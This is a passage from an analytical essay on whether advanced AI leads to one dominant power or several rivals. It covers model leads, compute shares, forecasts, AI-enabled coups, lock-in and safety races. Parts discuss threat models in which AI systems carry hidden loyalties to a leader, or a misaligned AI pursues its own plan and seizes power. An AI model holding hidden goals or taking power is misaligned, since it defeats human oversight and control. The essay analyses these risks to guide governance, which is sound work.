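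Scarce chips could also help a leader, though. A rival can quickly copy an algorithm but not a data centre, so if chips are the bottleneck, whoever owns the most has an advantage that is hard to steal. The company in Davidson's scenario gets its monopoly partly by buying most of the world's computing power. A chip shortage makes a sudden breakaway less likely, but it may favour a rich state or company that builds its lead over several years.

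Some states already have nuclear weapons, so their defence time is effectively zero against any attack those weapons can deter. Nuclear weapons also make failure far worse for the attacker. In the earlier example, if a failed attack is worth −1,000 because of nuclear retaliation, the attacker needs a 93 per cent chance of success. An AI leader would have to find a rival's submarines, disable its command systems or build an almost perfect missile defence, and be confident enough of success to risk its own cities. Greater intelligence might make all of this possible, but building and deploying the equipment would probably still take time, which the rival could use to respond.

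Deterrence works less well against the other routes. A state that is being outgrown has no single attack to retaliate against, and a threat of nuclear war over another country's growth rate may not be credible. A faction that takes over a government from inside gains control of its arsenal. The outgrowth argument leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, and a nuclear state that expects to be powerless in five years has a reason to act while it still can. A leader that wants to dominate without a war may be safest growing without alarming anyone, which is difficult if it also has to cut off trade and hoard its technology.

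## What current leads and forecasts say about the odds

By public measures, no AI developer in 2026 has a large enough lead to ignore its rivals. The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. In late May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another, and the uncertainty around each score spanned more than ten points.

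### How long a leader stays ahead

The top position used to be more secure. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

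That count treats every model as a separate competitor, so the leader changes even when one OpenAI model overtakes another. Counted by company, on Epoch's May scores, OpenAI led for about 15 weeks from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, then Google for about three weeks, OpenAI for 10 weeks from December, Google for about two weeks, and OpenAI for 14 weeks from March 2026. Claude Fable 5 took the lead by one point in June, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024, as ProPakistani reported. The lead passed between companies five times in ten months, but OpenAI held it for nearly nine-tenths of that period.

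OpenAI's leads were small, though. In December, GPT-5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 3 Pro by less than a point, well within the index's margin of error. A company that is usually slightly ahead is not close to dominating its rivals at the current pace of progress.

Short lags don't guarantee a multipolar outcome either. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the outcome also depends on how long attack and defence take, which the index doesn't measure.

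### Open models and Chinese models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. These models therefore give a rough idea of how far behind a well-equipped outsider would be. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported for Epoch AI in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Epoch compares this gap with the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so converting points into months is clearly imprecise.

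An open model can lag by only a few months and still score far below the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching what GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had reached 60 by then. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture.

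The gap between countries has been more stable than the gap between companies. According to Epoch AI, American developers built every model at the frontier of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* treats a seven-month lag as essentially parity. That is reasonable at today's pace but might not be for long. If capability doubled every month, the same lag would mean a 128-fold gap. For now, China can still check the United States because it has nuclear weapons and a large AI industry.

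### Who has the computing power

Shares of computing power may be a better guide to lasting advantage than benchmark scores, because data centres are hard to copy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is one Nvidia H100 chip or its equivalent, and the last column gives each developer's share of the five-company total.

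| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90% interval (millions) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. These positions can change quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its capacity tripled in 2026 while the other four companies doubled theirs, its share of the total would rise from 28 to 37 per cent. At that rate, one company would need several years to reach a majority of the total.

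The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies, including some that compete with them. Even SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. An owner could in principle cut off a rival, although it would lose a large customer.

Ownership is more concentrated than use, and is becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. All five companies are American, so 71 per cent is also a rough minimum for the share that American companies own. But Epoch AI's data misses some owners, and companies can keep chips outside their home country.

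Epoch AI estimates that three frontier laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A single company would therefore struggle to corner the supply. A government that could command every American owner of this computing power would start with nearly three times Google's share. On this measure, the United States is the most plausible single pole, ahead of any company in it.

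### State control and talks between states

The American government has so far discussed owning part of the AI companies rather than commanding them. In June 2026 President Trump said it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). The following month Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested giving American sovereign funds 5 per cent of each leading AI company. A 5 per cent shareholder can't normally tell a company what to do, so the companies would remain separate actors under such a plan. But a government that already owned shares might find it easier to demand more control in a crisis.

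Diplomacy between the United States and China, the two leading states, has moved faster. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

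None of these agreements pools control of AI or creates a body that could stop either country from withdrawing, so they don't combine the two AI powers into one, though they might make a world with two safer. They are also weak evidence that the balance will last, since a state can share test methods while trying to get further ahead.

The United States appears to be doing that with chips. On 16 November it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If chips become the main constraint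 on AI progress, that delay could matter more than the seven-month lag in models. China could shorten the delay by making better chips itself.

### Hidden leads and signs of acceleration

Rankings mostly cover released models, and developers sometimes have better ones they haven't released. In late November 2026 the forecasting site FutureSearch listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It also noted that OpenAI had significantly more capable internal models, one of which scored 0.875 on the BenchCAD 2.0 benchmark, compared with Astra's 0.594. In September OpenAI had withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor results on alignment tests. FutureSearch noted that OpenAI's competitors hold back stronger models too. Its text appears to be machine-written, so the details deserve some caution.

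Delaying releases hides a lead only if some developers delay longer than others. If every company releases its best model three months late, the gaps between public models are out of date but about the right size. If one company releases immediately and another waits six months, the two could look level when the second is six months ahead. To correct for this, outsiders would need to know when each company first had its model internally, which companies rarely have a reason to publish.

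A hidden lead would matter most if the hidden model were speeding up its owner's research. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026. This suggests that AI is doing a substantial share of the work, but we can't infer from it how much faster the work is going. Someone who delegates a quarter of their tasks may save far less than a quarter of their time if the hardest tasks, or checking the results, still take most of it. Competitors might also be delegating just as much.

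If AI-led research had already started a runaway acceleration, the best public scores should be rising faster and faster. They rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), by 20 points in the less than 14 months from then to GPT-5, and by about 11 points in the next ten months, up to Claude Fable 5. Progress therefore sped up in 2024, but these scores show no further acceleration up to June 2026. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research has been too weak to sustain itself.

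The steady trend is still only modest evidence against a future breakaway. Points on the index might not be equally hard to gain, and if a company kept its fastest-improving models private, their progress would not appear in the scores. The trend could also come from growth in chips and research spending, in which case it would not show what would happen if AI took over most of the research.

### Forecasts of who will lead

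FutureSearch has estimated when OpenAI will release a model that leads on more than half of the major benchmarks for at least four weeks. Its median date is March 2028, with a 10 per cent chance by mid-January 2027, a 25 per cent chance by mid-June 2027, and at least a 10 per cent chance that it never happens. The main obstacles are that rivals release new models every two to six weeks and that different companies lead in different skills. Anthropic is strongest in coding and long independent tasks, Google in automation, and OpenAI in mathematics.

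Leading on most benchmarks for a month would fall far short of dominating the world. If even that is unlikely in the near term, a company probably won't gain a decisive advantage just by continuing to release slightly better products. But the estimate is about one company and released models, so it provides almost no evidence about a sudden breakaway by a company that has stopped releasing its best work. An automated forecast also adds little to the arguments it is based on.

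Forecasters on the public site Metaculus have also directly estimated the probability that transformative AI will produce a singleton rather than a multipolar world (*Will transformative AI result in a singleton*, 2023). In February 2025 the forecast was 50 per cent, with 54 forecasters and a range from 17 to 74 per cent. By November 2025 it had dropped to 33 per cent, with 59 forecasters.

Many of the forecasters behind the 50 per cent figure held fairly strong views in opposite directions, rather than agreeing that the odds were even. If the range covers the middle half of the forecasts, as it usually does on Metaculus, about a quarter of the forecasters were below 17 per cent and another quarter were above 74 per cent.

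The drop to 33 per cent is also hard to interpret. If all forecasts had equal weight and those between 17 and 50 per cent were evenly spread, five newcomers with very low forecasts would have lowered the median by only about six points. Most of the change must have come from earlier forecasters revising their views or from Metaculus giving more weight to recent forecasts. Either way, a few people may have caused much of the 17-point fall, so its size is not a reliable measure of how much new evidence there was.

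Forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate. The question is due to resolve in 2050, and those who expect a hostile AI to take over have no reason to think anyone will score their forecasts. If forecasters use "singleton" in Bostrom's sense, their figure combines the odds of a misaligned takeover with those of human rule.

### A forecast in steps

The online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is more useful because it breaks the forecast into separate estimates that a reader can change. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading AI project will attempt a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it will attempt a multipolar one. It then puts the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, at one-quarter for a unipolar attempt and three-quarters for a multipolar one. The essay argues that a unipolar attempt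 is more dangerous because a race for dominance leaves little time for safety work and creates more potential for misuse.

Multiplying these gives 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or 17 per cent, for a successful unipolar outcome, and 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 per cent, for a successful multipolar one. The remaining 58 per cent is catastrophe. If humanity avoids catastrophe, the odds of a unipolar rather than a multipolar outcome are therefore 40 to 60.

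These odds depend heavily on definitions. The essay counts an outcome as multipolar if no nation has a decisive strategic advantage through the end of the century. This includes a single international project that builds a superintelligence to serve all the nuclear states, and a treaty enforced by AI systems so that no nation can ever take over. Under the working definition above, such an arrangement would be unipolar if its members could not leave. The essay does not divide its 25 per cent among these cases, so the third row of the table assumes that half of it belongs to arrangements of this kind.

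| Classification | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Only worlds without catastrophe | 40% | 60% | Excluded |
| The same, with half of the multipolar share reclassified | 70% | 30% | Excluded |
| As published, but every catastrophe is a takeover by one AI | 75% | 25% | Counted as unipolar |

The first two rows describe the same expected events, and the other two add only an assumption about details the author left open, yet the unipolar share ranges from 17 to 75 per cent.

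The odds also depend on the inputs. If a unipolar attempt had a one-half chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of one-quarter, the unipolar–multipolar odds, assuming no catastrophe, would move from 40–60 to about 57–43. The one-quarter and the two-thirds are one person's judgements and don't come from data. The same person thinks superintelligence will very probably be built eventually and gives a 50 per cent chance that this happens by the end of 2031.

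A commenter objected that the essay assumed AGI would give a nation a widely recognised decisive advantage before it threatened everyone's existence. The author replied that an AI takeover was the most likely outcome, and that a human group could gain such an advantage only if it had a large secret lead and had also solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, a combination the author thought unlikely. The reply makes the forecast more coherent, but it also means that the 40–60 split applies only to the minority of futures in which humans stay in control. A planner who also wants to prevent takeover can't use that split as the overall odds. Whether such uncertain odds justify weighting the two scenarios equally is a separate question.

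## What one dominant actor would put at stake

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to produce something to tax, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Plotters with enough obedient robots would not have needed that unit. AI that can replace soldiers, officials and workers would remove this limit on power, which does not depend on a constitution.

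### Seizing a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed how a small group could use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) draws three dangers from their work. Developers could make AI systems loyal to an individual leader rather than to an institution. They could hide such a loyalty so well that nobody detects it. A few people could also have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development.

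If AI systems are openly loyal to one person, opponents have a chance to object before the army depends on them. If the loyalty is hidden, a government could deploy the systems in good faith and not discover it until the day of the coup. Exclusive access makes a coup possible even with systems that simply follow orders, if only ten people can give those orders.

A coup leads to a unipolar outcome only if the captured state is dominant or becomes so. The coup could come first, and the new rulers could then impose the trade restrictions that Davidson thinks a country would need to outgrow the world. Dominance could also come first, and Forethought warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once nobody needs human labour for the economy or the army.

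Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Whoever builds a superintelligent system has to decide whom or what it obeys, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final authority, including over changes to any constitution the system follows. If superintelligent labour soon makes up more than 99 per cent of the economy, the board would in effect be a world government, and it alone would decide whether to hand power back. This argument assumes rapid, sustained, software-driven acceleration, which the public record up to mid-2026 did not show.

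### Losing control to the AI

A single misaligned system could seize power for itself, and a human coup might make this easier. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and could not easily use humans to control it while it did so. They would also want few people to know the plan, so few people could notice if the AI was following a different plan. If the commenter is right, work to prevent human coups also reduces the risk of AI takeover.

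A hostile AI takeover would be a disaster on any view for the people alive at the time, but its effect on the very long run is harder to judge. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that an AI that had disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so calling the long-run result bad assumes that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. Most people do believe that, but someone willing to make that comparison has no obvious reason to refuse others, such as whether American or Chinese hegemony would lead to a better future. Which humans win could then matter for as long as whether the winner is human or AI.

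### How one actor could make its rule permanent

Past tyrannies ended, but Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that those built on AGI might not. They define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Before a certain date many outcomes are possible, and afterwards only a few of them have more than a trivial probability. Society can keep changing after that date, but only within a narrow range. *What is lock-in?* quotes a narrower definition from Riedel, which starts from Bostrom's singleton. Under that definition, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they are stable.

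Forethought illustrates the method with a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. The power trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then requires every military and police system to obey the constitution, consult this AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building systems with other loyalties. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

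The other forces that used to end regimes would also weaken. Digital minds don't age. If Stalin had been able to train AGI copies of himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with them. Rulers could design new minds, and perhaps their biological descendants too, to approve of the regime, and would then not need to spy on them. Inventions would stop upsetting the social order once there was little left to invent, and a truly dominant power would have no foreign rivals.

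A regime doesn't need all these tools on its first day. If its leaders can make themselves very likely to survive for 10 years, they might use that decade to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the regime has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten stages, which last more than 10,000 years in total, but it will eventually fall. If the chance of failure starts at 5 per cent and halves at each stage, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of never falling. Permanence therefore requires rulers to keep getting better at holding power, and nobody has seen a regime do that for more than a few stages.

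Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The constitutional scheme assumes that its builders can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and verify that it has kept that goal. The saved original would also have to apply its text to situations nobody had imagined when the text was written, which might make the results unpredictable without making the regime any easier to remove.

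The evidence that rulers would want lock-in is much stronger. The Albigensian Crusade, which Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars of southern France in 1209, killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Even Forethought, a proponent of the lock-in hypothesis, expects only about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to be resolved this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. The other two-thirds would still be open in 2100.

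A single dominant actor would not need anyone else's agreement to bring about lock-in. Lock-in could also happen among rival states, if they signed a treaty that AGIs enforced indefinitely or were so well defended that borders never moved.

### One government's mistakes

Even a well-meaning dominant actor would make mistakes, and those mistakes would affect everyone. Suppose ten equally large countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of adopting a ruinous policy. On average a tenth of humanity suffers, the same as under one world government with a 10 per cent chance of making the same mistake. But the chance that everyone suffers is 1 in 10 billion with ten countries and 1 in 10 with one government. The countries that avoided the mistake can also take in refugees, help with rebuilding and show that another policy works. Real governments copy one another, so the difference is smaller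 in practice, though still large.

Careless wording alone can do damage. The Outer Space Treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the Moon were the main thing, although the other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more resources. States can renegotiate a treaty when they notice such a problem, but correcting it would be much harder if an AGI enforced the text everywhere and treated attempts to change it as rebellion. If the army, the courts and the power grid all ran on copies of one AI, a flaw in that AI would appear in all three at once.

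### What a singleton could do that rivals cannot

Having many actors creates some dangers. The United States and China might both prefer a slower AI transition, yet each may keep going for fear that the other will. A dominant actor could pause for five years to test its systems without anyone overtaking it. Even a large lead short of dominance would help. Forethought suggests that a leading country could keep humans involved in AI research and choose not to pool its companies' chips, although pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

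*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gave low odds to attempts at unipolarity, largely because of the danger of racing for dominance. An actor that reached dominance with its AI under control would no longer face that danger or the danger of great-power war.

Bostrom made a broader case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they require scarce materials and large facilities. If physics had allowed people to make them at home, and one person in a million wanted to use one, the world would have had to stop about 8,000 people.

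Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that for almost any action, someone will want to take it. He considers extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance as remedies, and a singleton could provide both.

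A singleton has an advantage against this kind of danger because only one government has to succeed. If 195 states each have an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping every home-made bomb within their borders over some period, the chance that all of them succeed is only 14 per cent. An equally reliable world government would have a 99 per cent chance. Having many governments is safer when one success is enough to limit the damage, but a single government is safer when one failure anywhere is enough to destroy everyone. Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and Bostrom presents his hypothesis as something to investigate and does not claim that it justifies total surveillance.

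A singleton powerful enough to do this could still be a democracy. It could be a federation that left most decisions to its members and controlled only the few technologies that could kill everyone. Its people could be freer than people in a world where rival states feared each other and kept permanent emergency powers.

### Accountability without rivals

Nobody outside a unipolar actor can check it, so accountability has to come from within. Elections and courts work partly because a ruler who ignores them faces consequences. Citizens can strike, withhold taxes, leave the country or refuse to serve, and officers can side with the courts. AI labour would weaken most of these threats, and in a world with one power, citizens would have nowhere to go outside its reach.

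A court's authority would then depend on whom the AI systems obeyed. To divide command, designers could, for example, require approval from the legislature and a court before any system used force against citizens, and the government could buy the systems from several developers. The technology that enables lock-in could also protect the public. An AGI able to protect a dictator from a revolt could be just as effective at enforcing a constitution, for instance by stopping a president from cancelling elections.

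But the constitution would need some way to change, or the founders' moral and practical mistakes would stay in force. If one body could amend it, whoever captured that body could remove the limits on their own power. Requiring approval from several bodies elected in different years would slow capture while still allowing corrections, but it wouldn't stop a patient faction that controlled what voters saw and heard.

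Majority rule also leaves minorities exposed. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the possibility that a majority might ban the best things a future society could have. It compares this with the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider among the best goods money can buy. If one country bans something valuable, people elsewhere can still discover its value, but if a world government bans it, people might never find out.

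Relying on the ruler's good character is riskier still. Forethought expects the people most likely to become world dictators to have above-average levels of sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. This applies less to a board that acquires power almost by accident than to people who fight their way to the top. A democratic singleton is therefore possible, but its safeguards have to be in place before it becomes dominant, while other people can still insist on them.

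### Concentrated power and moral error

A dominant actor could avoid cruelty and still waste most of the future's potential value. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes surviving (avoiding a near-total loss of value this century) from flourishing (how good the future is if humanity survives). In its illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but the future is then only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent × 10 per cent). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent × 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much.

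The result depends on the 10 per cent figure, which rests on the claim that very good futures are a narrow target. Someone who expects a surviving world to be 80 per cent as good as possible would find the two gains equal, at 16 per cent each. The calculation also covers only the sizes of the problems, not how hard they are to solve. MacAskill regards doubts about whether anyone can improve flourishing as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

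*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes two ways a very good future might come about. Most people might come to hold the right moral views and act on them, or only some people might, and they would then trade and compromise with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the second is more likely. Concentrated power could block it, because the few people in power may not include anyone who holds the right views and would bargain for them.

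Suppose one person in a thousand holds the right view and rulers are a random sample of humanity.

| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one holds the view | Average share of power held by people with the view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

The last column is the same in every row. A lone dictator will almost certainly have the wrong view, but in the one case in a thousand where the dictator has the right one, that view governs everything. Concentration therefore makes the average outcome worse only if a small share of power secures a more than proportional share of the value. Trade could have that effect, if people with unusual values can get what they care about, in exchange for little, from others who hardly want it. Without enforceable deals, the argument that concentration worsens the average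 outcome fails, but one ruler is still a much bigger gamble than ten thousand.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future is about 10,000 to 1 million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people alive today. More powerholders allow more trade and perhaps better reflection, but they also make conflict and coordination failures more likely. The estimate leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness. The estimate is an argument against rule by a junta, but a single world government could easily share power among a million people.

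Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively favours spreading power fairly widely while improving people's ability to coordinate. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. If 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on themselves at 1 and a dollar spent on such a good at 0.01, each person acting alone will keep the dollar. But if they all contribute a dollar, each gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, ten times as much. A dictator with the same preferences and all the money would spend every dollar on themselves. On these assumptions, the best arrangement has many powerholders and an institution that can bind them, which describes a democratic singleton quite well.

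A dictator might also think less carefully about morality, because nobody could demand a justification or make them consider an opposing argument. This assumes that rulers reflect mainly under social pressure. A dictator who sincerely wanted criticism could ask AI advisers for it, and might later decide to give up power. Forethought accepts that possibility but expects many dictators to entrench themselves instead.

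### When governance can still change the outcome

Legislators, employees, allies and rivals can all demand concessions from the leading project until it becomes dominant, after which they can only make requests that it is free to refuse. Governance for a unipolar outcome therefore has most of its leverage early, and the opportunities to use that leverage end at different times.

The first step is to agree on the project's charter, which determines who gives the AI orders, what the AI must refuse to do and who can change the rules. These terms are easiest to negotiate while nobody knows who will benefit from them. Two safeguards against coups, checks for hidden loyalties and limits on executives' access, have to come next, before armies and ministries rely on the systems, because a later audit might find a problem that nobody has the power to fix.

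Other countries have some influence for a little longer. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and new factories are slow to build. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. They would lose it once the leader could make everything itself. To have a say in how the project distributes power, they would need to attach conditions to their supplies before then.

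Negotiators who can't agree on permanent rules could settle for temporary ones. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. After five years, talks started on definitive agreements, which came into force four years later. That pace would be too slow in a fast takeoff. If capability doubled every four months, it would double 27 times in those nine years. Forethought suggests that laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

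An expiry clause still needs someone to enforce it. A dominant government could ignore the expiry date, unless its AI systems would stop following its orders once its mandate ran out. Engineers would have to build in that limit while the government still needed other people's consent.

The deadline could also come before the technology for permanent rule exists. If rulers can use ten secure years in power to secure another ten, the opportunity may end once they have the first ten. People still disagree about whether the United States had a decisive advantage in 1945, so outsiders may not recognise the moment when it comes. Planners who wait for proof of dominance before working on the charter will probably start too late, when the ruler no longer needs to listen to them.

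## What several competing actors would put at stake

Rivals can restrain one another, but they can also push one another into risks that none would take alone. A company that spends six more months testing its AI may lose to one that doesn't, and if the less-tested system fails badly enough, both companies suffer along with everyone else.

### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the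 AI doesn't, the resulting disaster hits every team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score.

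In an example with two teams, enmity (e) and µ are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose the same safety level, s, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also makes its AI 0.01 less safe in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, at s × e = 1/2, so both teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

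With five teams, the gain from cutting corners is the same, but a team would have won anyway in only one case in five. It therefore has less to lose and lowers its safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent. The table shows this case and some others, calculated with formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derived.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
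|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every comparable case. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but at a µ of 5 they lower it from 3 to 1 per cent if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams, and more teams make a narrow gap more likely.

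In the model, all risk comes from cutting corners on safety, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. Because this is an assumption about how hard AI is to control, the model can't show that a sole developer would be safe. The race also ends with one winner, whose AI Armstrong and colleagues assume to be very powerful. The danger arises while several teams compete, but the result may well be a unipolar world, so counting racing only against multipolar outcomes misplaces some of the risk.

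### What later race models change

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65 per cent at 6 and 99 per cent at 50. Less decisive races are usually safer, because states have less reason to skimp on safety when doing so adds little to their chance of winning.

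Whether secrecy is safer than openness also depends on how decisive the race is. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart, and relax, or that they are close, and cut corners. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6. As an illustration, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the United States, believing itself far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. One case doesn't test the model, but it shows how secrecy could cause a race that accurate information would have calmed.

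The danger grows if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, an enmity of 0.9 cuts the safety level that uninformed states choose to 55 per cent of what it would otherwise be, provided they were already taking less than full precautions. Each state then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution, while its rival gets much of the benefit.

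In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race in which states can wait to use a risky technology until they understand it better. They find that a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds off unless it catches up. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology anyway, because that is its only good chance of winning. They conclude that a neck-and-neck race can in that case be safer than one with a clear leader. They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, since states that had been holding back may decide it is now safe enough to use.

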